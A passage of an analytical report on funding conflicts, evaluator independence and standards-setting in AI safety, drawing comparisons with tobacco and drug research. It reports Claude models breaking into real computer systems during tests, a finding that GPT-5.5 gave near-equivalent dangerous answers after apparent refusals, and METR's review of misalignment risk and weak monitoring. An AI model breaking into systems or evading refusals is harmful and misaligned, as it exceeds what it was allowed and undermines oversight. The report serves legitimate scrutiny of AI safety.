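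The cigarette companies won limits on what the foundation could do. It could not lobby or take part in political campaigns, and it could not use the education money for a "personal attack on, or vilification of" any person or company. Most of the education payments after 2003 also depended on the companies in the settlement keeping at least 99.05 per cent of the American cigarette market. Those payments stopped because smaller manufacturers took more than the remaining 0.95 per cent. The foundation's future income had depended on the dominance of the companies it was campaigning against, though it had saved enough to carry on.

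The American Legacy Foundation's "truth" advertisements told teenagers that cigarette companies were manipulating them. In one radio spot, a dog walker called the cigarette maker Lorillard and offered to sell it dog urine, because urine and cigarettes both contain urea. Lorillard said this broke the ban on vilification in the settlement that created the foundation. The companies were not free to stop paying the foundation, so Lorillard needed a court to act against it. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in 2006.

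Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for about 22 per cent of the fall in smoking among American school students from 1999 to 2002, or about 1.6 percentage points of a drop from 25.3 to 18 per cent. Some of the researchers worked for the foundation, so they had an interest in the result. An earlier study by Farrelly's group compared the foundation's advertisements with Philip Morris's own youth campaign. Cigarette money paid for both, but Philip Morris controlled only its own. Teenagers who had seen the foundation's advertisements held stronger anti-tobacco attitudes, while those who had seen Philip Morris's generally did not.

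### Committing before the results are in

The sponsorship effect may come partly from researchers choosing what to emphasise after they see the data. Suppose a trial of a useless heart drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking like a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the researchers must name one main outcome beforehand, the chance that this outcome will look like a benefit is only 5 per cent.

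Trial registration makes researchers state their plans for a trial publicly. The US government opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients, which gave researchers a strong reason to register.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's heart institute. The 30 trials published before 2000 had not been registered in a public registry, and 17 of them (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. The 25 published from 2000 onwards had been registered, and 2 of them (8 per cent) found such a benefit.

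Registration is not the only possible explanation. By the 2000s, many heart patients were already taking statins and better blood pressure drugs, so a new treatment had less room to improve on their care. Researchers may also have found the most effective treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternatives, since the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and industry co-funding made no difference to the results. But registration began at about the same time for all the trials, so they couldn't separate its effect from those of other changes around 2000.

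The most persuasive detail is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. Without a public record of the plan, researchers could have presented those benefits as the main findings, making about half of the later trials look successful. Registration probably explains a good part of the fall, though nobody can say how much. The trials show what happens when researchers can no longer choose their main outcome afterwards, but they are weaker evidence about companies because the government funded them.

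A trial registry also needs someone to check it. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading journals with their registered plans and found that 58 had misreported outcomes badly enough to need a correction. They wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Goldacre found that only 41 per cent of trials covered by a US reporting law had posted their results on time, and the government had not fined anyone.

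### When disclosure makes advice worse

Declaring a payment is much easier than refusing it, which may be why disclosure is common. Since 2014 the US government has published drug and device companies' payments to doctors in a searchable register, but few patients use it. In a national survey by Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues, 65 per cent of respondents had in the past year seen a doctor who had received such a payment, but only 5 per cent knew whether their own doctor had.

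Patients who do know may not be better off. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely sent them suggestions. On average, the advisers suggested about $16 when they earned more for accurate guesses, about $20 when they secretly earned more for high guesses, and about $24 when the guessers knew about this incentive.

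The guessers discounted the advice once they knew, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, so their guesses became less accurate. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or because they felt that people who had been warned could look after themselves. Real doctors have reputations and see the same patients again, so they may behave better than strangers giving advice about a jar of coins.

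Advisers in that experiment could not refuse the incentive. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, the prospect of disclosing it led more of them to avoid it. A register may therefore do more by embarrassing doctors than by informing patients. Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda (2020) compared doctors on either side of the Massachusetts border after the state passed a disclosure law, and found that those in Massachusetts prescribed less of three heavily marketed classes of drug. The state also restricted gifts to doctors at the time, so disclosure may not explain the whole difference.

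Disclosure also gives other people information they can check. Researchers could not have measured the sponsorship effect without knowing who had paid for which study.

### A seat for the other side

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that a regulator and a company both do better if they cooperate, with the company fixing problems promptly and the regulator forgiving small mistakes. But they also recognized that cooperation requires trust, repeated contact and discretion, which make capture easier.

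Ayres and Braithwaite proposed keeping the cooperation between regulator and company but adding a third party, which they called tripartism. A public interest group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same power to sue or prosecute. A company that had won over an inspector would then have to win over the group too. Since companies can also co-opt groups, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role.

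Tripartism goes well beyond ordinary consultation. In the American drug fee talks, consumer groups had only separate meetings, but under tripartism one of them would have attended the negotiations with industry. A group with three employees could hardly do that, so the seat would be of little use without money for staff.

Ayres and Braithwaite argued mainly from game theory, and no country has adopted their full scheme widely enough to test it. Workplace safety offers a partial test, because American law lets workers' representatives accompany inspectors. David Weil found in 1991 that unionised workplaces got more inspections and higher penalties. Alison Morantz found in 2013 that unionised coal mines had substantially fewer serious injuries and deaths. Unionised mines differ from others in many ways, but these results fit Ayres and Braithwaite's argument. The main danger is that a group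 could reject every reasonable compromise and leave the regulator and the company fighting over trivial breaches.

### What overseers lose by keeping their distance

An overseer that refuses all contact with an industry may lose knowledge, money and access to data. Evaluators of AI models also depend on companies for access, whatever their policies on financial conflicts of interest.

Of these, knowledge is the easiest to get safely. In Finland and Ireland, tobacco companies can comment on proposed rules, but officials do not negotiate with them. *Who calls the shots in tobacco control policy* reports that a few interviewees found these comments useful, for instance on how to put a rule into effect. Governments can also require companies by law to report data, though officials still have to judge whether the data are accurate. Fooks and colleagues report that Norway's finance ministry has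 used industry figures on smuggling to set tobacco taxes despite doubts about their accuracy.

Shared funding and compulsory payments deal with the money problem, which exclusion alone can't do. Access to information is a harder problem. The Health Effects Institute got Harvard's confidential data because it had spent more than a decade earning the trust of both sides in a bitter dispute. A new overseer can't wait that long, so it needs a legal right to information like the one Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. Trial registration avoids much of the access problem because anyone can compare a published trial with its public plan.

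### What the successful cases share

The Health Effects Institute, the settlement foundation and trial registration are the clearest successes, although the evidence for registration is less certain. The EPA, the state attorneys general and the journals, respectively, had power over the companies and helped set the terms. Companies accepted them because they needed credible research, a settlement or a place to publish.

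The important decisions also came before anyone knew the results. Sponsors of the Six Cities reanalysis could suggest questions at the start but could not choose the answer, and the cigarette companies had to keep paying for advertisements they hated. Outsiders could use the published commentaries, the registered plans or the text of the settlement to see when someone broke the rules. Enforcement was best where somebody had both the power and a reason to act, and trial registries and Article 5.3 are still weak in this respect.

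The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and the tobacco companies' research council also had some formal independence, but the companies that funded them had shaped the terms.

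## Who pays for AI safety research and evaluation

AI companies, their investors and their employees pay for much of the research into whether AI is safe. At the Health Effects Institute, a government agency shares the cost and helps set the terms. No agency does this for AI safety, so the third-party evaluators that test AI models or review companies' safety claims have mostly negotiated their own terms.

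### Where the money comes from

Nobody publishes a reliable total for AI safety spending. The figures below include single grants, plans and pledges, so adding them up would be misleading.

| Source | Recent figure | Tie to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own safety teams | No comparable published totals | Direct |
| Company grants to outsiders | $7.5 million from OpenAI to one research fund | Direct, though others may choose the projects |
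| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants being finalised in 2026 | Owns about a quarter of OpenAI |
| Coefficient Giving | $36 million to one research group | Its main donor was an early investor in Anthropic |
| Anthropic's seven founders | Roughly $176 billion pledged to all causes, at the share price in November 2026 | Their wealth is mostly company shares |
| UK government | £100 million in 2023 for what became its AI Security Institute | None, but the institute needs companies' cooperation |

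Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, according to Fortune (2026). Even with a company's full accounts, it would be hard to say how much it spends on safety, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model easier to sell.

Company grants to outsiders are small compared with the companies' revenues. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. They and several philanthropists then started its AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million. OpenAI later gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for research on making AI systems do what people intend. That is about a fifth of the fund's £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money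 does not influence how the fund selects projects. This separates funding from project selection, as the Health Effects Institute does. However, the AI Security Institute also tests OpenAI's models, so the grant creates a small financial tie between the company and a government body that checks it.

### Foundations and donors with AI shares

The OpenAI Foundation is OpenAI's nonprofit parent. In January 2026 it held 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, and the two boards shared all but one member, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Despite its name, it is legally a public charity, so it doesn't have to pay out 5 per cent of its assets a year as most large American foundations do, which would be $6.5 billion on $130 billion. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor promises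 at least $1 billion over the next year, as part of much larger long-term plans.

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, heads the foundation's AI resilience programme, which covers biological threats, cybersecurity, young people and the safety of AI models. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he calls for "independent institutions to evaluate model safety". The foundation owns a quarter of OpenAI, so if it pays for such institutions, a damaging finding about OpenAI's products could reduce the value of its own endowment.

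Some critics called a $2 million OpenAI grant programme on AI's harms "grantwashing", arguing that small grants entangle researchers while leaving the largest risks unaddressed. But a grant doesn't always silence the recipient. PICO California, a network of community groups, belongs to a coalition that has campaigned for more independent control of OpenAI's foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that PICO California accepted $450,000 from the foundation, with no special limits on its advocacy, and planned to stay in the coalition.

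Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has funded AI safety since before OpenAI existed. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 and has since reportedly moved his stake into a charitable vehicle. If so, he would no longer profit personally from a rise in Anthropic's share price, but his charities would have more to give away.

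Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes these personal ties and discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.

All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer put the seven pledges at $37.8 billion, using a *Forbes* estimate that each founder owned about 1.8 per cent of it. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). The same calculation now gives about $176 billion, though the true figure is probably somewhat lower because the company has issued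 new shares that reduce each founder's percentage.

The founders may not keep their pledges, and much of the money would probably go to causes such as malaria. But if 1 per cent of the $176 billion went to AI safety, that would be nearly fifty times the size of the Alignment Project. Other employees also have shares to give away. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that, before the listing, Coefficient's chief executive expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public.

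A list of several funders can look more varied than it is. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group FAR.AI describes its funding base as diverse and names five principal supporters:

- Coefficient Giving, whose main donor is Moskovitz
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn
- Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief Eric Schmidt co-founded
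- a Georgetown University centre that has relied heavily on Coefficient
- the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt all took part in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. They may have sold or given away their shares since, and may disagree about a great deal. But someone who wanted FAR.AI's income to be independent of AI companies' success would have to ask about the investments of every funder on its list.

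### Dependence on access, computing and jobs

An evaluator that refuses company money still needs the company's models. Anyone can test a released model through its public service, but only the developer can let outsiders test an unreleased one or see how it was trained. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. A company that dislikes an evaluator's work can invite a different one next time, a threat similar to that of losing a grant.

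Free computing has a similar effect. Suppose a thorough test uses $400,000 of computing at list prices, and the evaluator has $2 million a year to spend. Five such tests would use its whole budget and leave nothing for staff. If AI companies supply the computing free, the evaluator can run the same tests and keep its budget, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, refuses payment from AI companies but has accepted free model access and computing credits.

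In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. METR's staff have since begun working inside Anthropic. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that OpenAI's pilot was much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

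*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of an assessment by the nonprofit Transluce. Its staff get six weeks at OpenAI, from early December, to examine the company's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI doesn't pay them, but it covers the computing, approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Those may be the company's most advanced and important models, and the public could learn the least about them.

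Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how the restrictions affected its conclusions. It will also give a full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That lets Transluce appeal to the committee, though the foundation's finances depend on OpenAI.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has placed six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer says a safety test was skipped, Apollo may be able to report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

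The last kind of dependence comes from the prospect of a future job. Patent examiners were more lenient towards firms that later hired them, and an AI evaluator's likely next employer is often the company whose models they test. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites METR's own disclosures that one person who worked on its November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic. OpenAI's arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

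### What evaluators' written policies allow

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Money from their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it | Refuses it from executives and from people it works with on major risk decisions |
| Transluce | Allows it with disclosure, but received none in 2025 | Accepts it: 38% of 2025 revenue |
| SecureBio | Developers usually pay for its evaluations | Accepts it |
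| Epoch AI | Accepts it | No rule reported |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, MIRI | Varies | No published policy in March 2026 |

METR told Transformer that it is usually stricter than its policy requires and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The policy still allows gifts from a company's other employees, who may own valuable shares.

Transluce gives the clearest figures. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees supplied 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue and OpenAI employees 6 per cent, all in unconditional donations. The policy bars people with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating its systems. It also treats the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer, because largely the same people govern the foundation and OpenAI. However, it counts donors as employees only if they work at the company when they give, so the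 figures exclude former employees who still hold valuable shares.

SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, relies on keeping its AI testing separate from the work that the OpenAI Foundation funds. One division builds systems to detect outbreaks and received $17.2 million from the foundation in 2026. The other tests AI models, including OpenAI's, and has its own leadership and budget. In April, while the grant was still under discussion, the testing division published a critical assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The assessment found that, on several tests, the model seemed to refuse a dangerous question but then gave a closely related answer that would be almost as useful.

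The timing makes this good evidence that the separation worked on that occasion. But OpenAI also paid for the assessment itself, a more direct tie that this evidence doesn't address.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Epoch disclosed only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them, along with the answers. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder. Some mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it did, but readers of the announcement couldn't have known that OpenAI had access to them.

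### The evaluators' letter and its critics

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups that Transluce founded and chairs, published an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of many claims about AI. It sets five minimum conditions:

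1. Evaluators control what they write. The company doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them and doesn't make any payment depend on their findings.
2. Companies use several evaluators with different expertise and let them disagree in public.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Redactions are temporary and protect only things such as security, privacy and trade secrets.
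4. Companies don't retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a dispute.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff.

OpenAI's pilot meets the second condition reasonably well but fails the fifth, because Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Goodfire's part in the pilot is hard to reconcile with the first condition. The company makes tools for studying the inner workings of AI models, and its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

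The letter doesn't object to company funding in itself, or to donations from company staff or people who own AI shares. It asks for a secure source of funding but doesn't say what that would be. Tech Policy Press has published one proposal, in which companies would pool their money in an assessment fund that the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Pooling would stop any one company from punishing an evaluator by withdrawing its money. But the companies run the Forum, so the fund would also need an independent board and preferably a second source of money.

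Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) is the most detailed published attack on the Forum. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that these charities create the evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the people involved belong to or take money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the facts would trust an assessment materially less. He thinks most people would trust it less if the companies were BP and Shell.

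His second article examines the Forum's written standard, AEF-1. The standard covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors, so it misses someone who left such a job last month or has an offer of one. Scientific journals commonly ask about the past few years, and *PNAS* asks about the past four. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose any shares a competitor holds in them, but it doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Competitor investment is already an issue, because Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI.

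Bak-Coleman is right about these gaps, and the Forum could close most of them by copying rules that medical journals already use. His case that the evaluations are "clearly captured" is much weaker. He documents shared donors and careers but doesn't identify any finding that these ties changed. Some of the overlap is hard to avoid in a young field.

Shared beliefs could also bias evaluators in more than one direction. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism. Many effective altruists think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so an evaluator who shares that view might overstate the danger of a model, even one made by a donor's company.

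METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside, and points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The same is true of every voluntary arrangement described here, however honest the evaluator is.

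### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews are the best evidence that evaluators are still useful despite these ties. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. METR's first review of 2026, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low.

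In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with that rating as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

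Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions after the company's comments. The power to veto still matters when judging METR's record as a whole, because the public might never learn of a vetoed review. If a company allowed nine reviews and blocked a tenth, a reader who saw only the nine would think too highly of its models.

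METR got much deeper access for two reports in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

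One reason to suspect bias is that METR ended up agreeing with Anthropic's "low" rating in both areas, which is probably what the company most needs from an outside review. But METR told the public that Anthropic's argument was inadequate and its monitoring weaker than it looked, which an evaluator trying to please the company would be unlikely to do. Anthropic also widened METR's access after the critical review early in the year. These reports make crude bias unlikely, but they can't rule out a small bias in close calls, like the one researchers found in drug trials.

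### How to measure a sponsorship effect

No published study appears to have measured a sponsorship effect in AI safety. Repeating Cochrane's comparison of company-funded and independent drug trials for AI evaluations would be difficult. If independent evaluators gave a favourable verdict 50 per cent of the time and company-funded ones 64 per cent, about the gap Cochrane found, a researcher would need roughly 190 evaluations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. In-depth reviews of frontier AI companies are still far rarer than that. Evaluators with company ties may also get better access, so a simple comparison could not separate the effect of money from the effect of knowing more.

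It would be more practical to compare how the same evaluators treat different companies. Suppose two evaluators score the danger of models from company X and a rival out of ten, and only the first takes money from X's staff:

| | Company X | Rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator with donors at X | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Evaluator without them | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Both evaluators think X's model is safer, but the first favours it by one point more than the second. A single result like this could be chance. If the gap recurred across many models, and both evaluators had similar access, the donors would be a likely explanation. Where evaluators write reports instead of giving scores, readers who don't know the funders could score the reports.

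Researchers could also study the effects of Anthropic's share listing, which has made many potential donors much richer at a known date. They could record now what each safety group studies and recommends, then check whether groups that later receive large gifts change more than similar groups that don't. As with the university energy centres, they would need the dates and amounts of gifts, and would have to account for donors choosing groups that already suited them.

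### How far the tobacco comparison holds

Tobacco companies paid for research that helped cast doubt on the harm their products did, whereas AI companies often pay for research that reports harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a testing partner had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which the company found while gathering records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records for more incidents.

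The company's August Risk Report was also frank. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in one of its safeguards that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that some of the disclosures were alarming and that Anthropic didn't have to make them. The tobacco companies' public statements from the 1950s and 1960s contain no similar disclosures.

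But reporting harm can sometimes serve an AI company's interest. A model that can break into computers is also powerful, which may impress customers and investors. Being frank can earn regulators' trust, and finding a fault lets the company fix it. A cigarette maker, by contrast, could do little with proof that smoke caused cancer, because it could not sell cigarettes without smoke.

The stronger objection is that companies and their staff may prefer to fund work that makes AI models safer to sell over work that would delay or stop them. Transformer quotes Karnofsky arguing for measures that let companies reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down". It predicts that groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, will get little from Anthropic's staff. The head of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group in order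 to serve Anthropic's interests. She has a stake in the dispute, and a funder that thinks a pause is a bad idea could reject PauseAI for that reason alone.

The search for a safe cigarette, which threatened sales less than quitting did, is therefore a closer parallel than the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the harms of smoking. If AI funders behave similarly, the field could learn a lot about safer models and little about when to stop building more capable ones, even if every funded study were accurate. As in the industrial selection model, this could happen without anyone changing their mind.

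The evidence for this is thin. The OpenAI Foundation's four resilience areas don't include slowing development, but a funder can't cover everything. Some company-supported work could also slow AI down. Anthropic's critics, for example, could cite METR's finding about the early warning threshold to demand stricter safeguards. Counting grants by topic would help settle the question, particularly if the count included rejected proposals.

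### The funding warning signs in AI

The signs below come from the documented cases of funded research and charities.

| Warning sign | In AI safety | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses the projects or researchers | Partly present | Companies decide which evaluators to admit, and OpenAI approves Transluce's staff. The UK institute runs the selection for the Alignment Project |
| The sponsor reviews drafts, controls the data or can end the arrangement | Present | Anthropic and OpenAI have redaction rights, and both can withdraw access |
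| A well-funded programme seldom studies harms or alternatives | Partly present | Company-funded work often reports harm, but there may be little money for research on slowing AI |
| The field settles on a cheap measure that companies prefer | Unknown | Evaluators often have little time, but they are still arguing about what to measure |
| Researchers lose support after unwelcome findings | Absent so far | METR gained access after criticising Anthropic |
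| The company cites research without saying that it paid | Partly present | OpenAI did this with FrontierMath in a public announcement |
| The institution hides the amounts, dates or conditions of its funding | Partly present | Transluce publishes shares of revenue and its terms with OpenAI, while other groups have no published policy on staff donations |
| One company or industry supplies most of a group's income | Unknown | Transluce got 38 per cent of its revenue from the staff of two companies, but few groups publish comparable figures |

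## Who writes the standards and official assessments for AI safety

An evaluator can't say whether an AI model passed until somebody decides what counts as passing. Companies, governments and standards committees are deciding this through several processes, and companies control some of these processes much more than others.

| Route | Who writes the text | Who approves it | Legal force | Late 2026 |
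|---|---|---|---|---|
| European standards committee, JTC 21 | Experts who join through national standards bodies | National bodies vote, then the European Commission reviews the result | Voluntary, but following a recognised standard counts as complying with the law | The main duties the standards support begin in December 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent chairs, after consulting companies and others | The Commission and EU governments | A voluntary way to meet binding duties | In use since August 2025 |
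| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government staff, with outside advice | The US Commerce Department | None by itself | Relies mainly on voluntary cooperation |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its staff and member companies | Its member companies | None by itself | Publishes shared practices |

### The European committee

The EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risks, use suitable data and allow human oversight, but it gives little detail on how. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, Europe's main standards bodies, to write standards with the details on ten subjects, and they gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. A company can comply without following the standards, but then it has to show that its own method is good enough. Most makers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance,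 with no outside check beforehand.

Experts draft the standards in five working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers and try to reach consensus. National delegations hold the votes. Four EU-funded organisations, including the European trade union confederation (ETUC), represent workers, consumers, the environment and small businesses. They can take part but can't vote. Once a draft is ready, anyone in a member country can comment on it during a public enquiry, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains.

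CEN and CENELEC don't publish the committee's membership. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages for its report *Bias baked in* (2025) and found 143 people who said they were involved, or whose colleagues said so. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55 per cent of the total. Universities and think tanks accounted for 23, and civil society for 13. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee, although more than half of the corporate members worked for European companies.

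The Commission told the group that the committee had more than 200 experts. Assuming there were exactly 200, the corporate share would be 39 per cent if none of the 57 missing from LinkedIn worked for a company or consultancy, and 68 per cent if all of them did. Companies are the largest category either way, but whether they hold a majority depends on where the missing experts work.

The national committees that instruct the delegations look similar. Industry held 30 of the 52 seats on the Dutch committee, and only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. As at ISO, the same multinational can sit on several national committees. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced much the same opinion and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A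 head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on, but usually has a good deal of influence over it.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls an industry majority "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and says that civil society has far more experts on this committee than on those for other safety laws. It also defends the process as transparent because the standards bodies' code of conduct makes transparency a principle. That is a weak answer to a complaint about a missing membership list, particularly since the same code forbids participants from revealing who else attended. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, was more forthcoming, agreeing that large companies usually have more resources than non-profits. He said that many participants prefer standards about good practice to enforceable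 requirements. He had also published a list of the committee's projects, which he called highly unusual.

The group took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, which opened an inquiry described in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The legal scholar Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw would go further and have the Commission itself lead the work on politically contested digital standards, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

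### A definition that got stricter

One dispute is better evidence than seat counts of whether companies got the text they wanted, because an industry-edited draft existed before the European committee started work.

A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published in 2023. An expert who sat on both the international committee and the European one, JTC 21, said that big technology companies, mainly American, pushed hard for JTC 21 to use the standard for the AI Act's rules on quality management. The same Microsoft employee was JTC 21's editor on quality management.

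The problem was what the standard meant by "risk". ISO treats it as risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 200 disabled applicants a year. The company expects the resulting complaints to cost €50,000, while fixing the program would cost €300,000. A manager who counts only risk to the company could reasonably decide not to fix it, but under the Act the harm to the applicants counts whether or not they complain.

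JTC 21's members went through the ISO standard line by line, kept what fitted the Act and replaced the rest. The committee's own draft on quality management went out for public enquiry in October 2025. The Commission has confirmed that the ISO standard's idea of risk does not match the Act's. On this provision, the European text became stricter than the industry-edited ISO standard, despite the companies' numerical strength.

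But the argument held up work on quality management for more than a year, and companies can benefit from delay too. The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. When they were late, the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that big companies were stalling. Nobody has shown this, and the critics of the ISO text, who were right to insist on a new one, also lengthened the process. The committee also had only about two years to do an enormous job.

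To catch up, CEN and CENELEC decided in late 2025 that a standard could skip the usual final vote if it did well at the public enquiry, and that a small group would finish the most delayed drafts. ETUC describes a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments. A company with four experts on the committee can meet a short deadline more easily than a trade union with one.

### The Code of Practice

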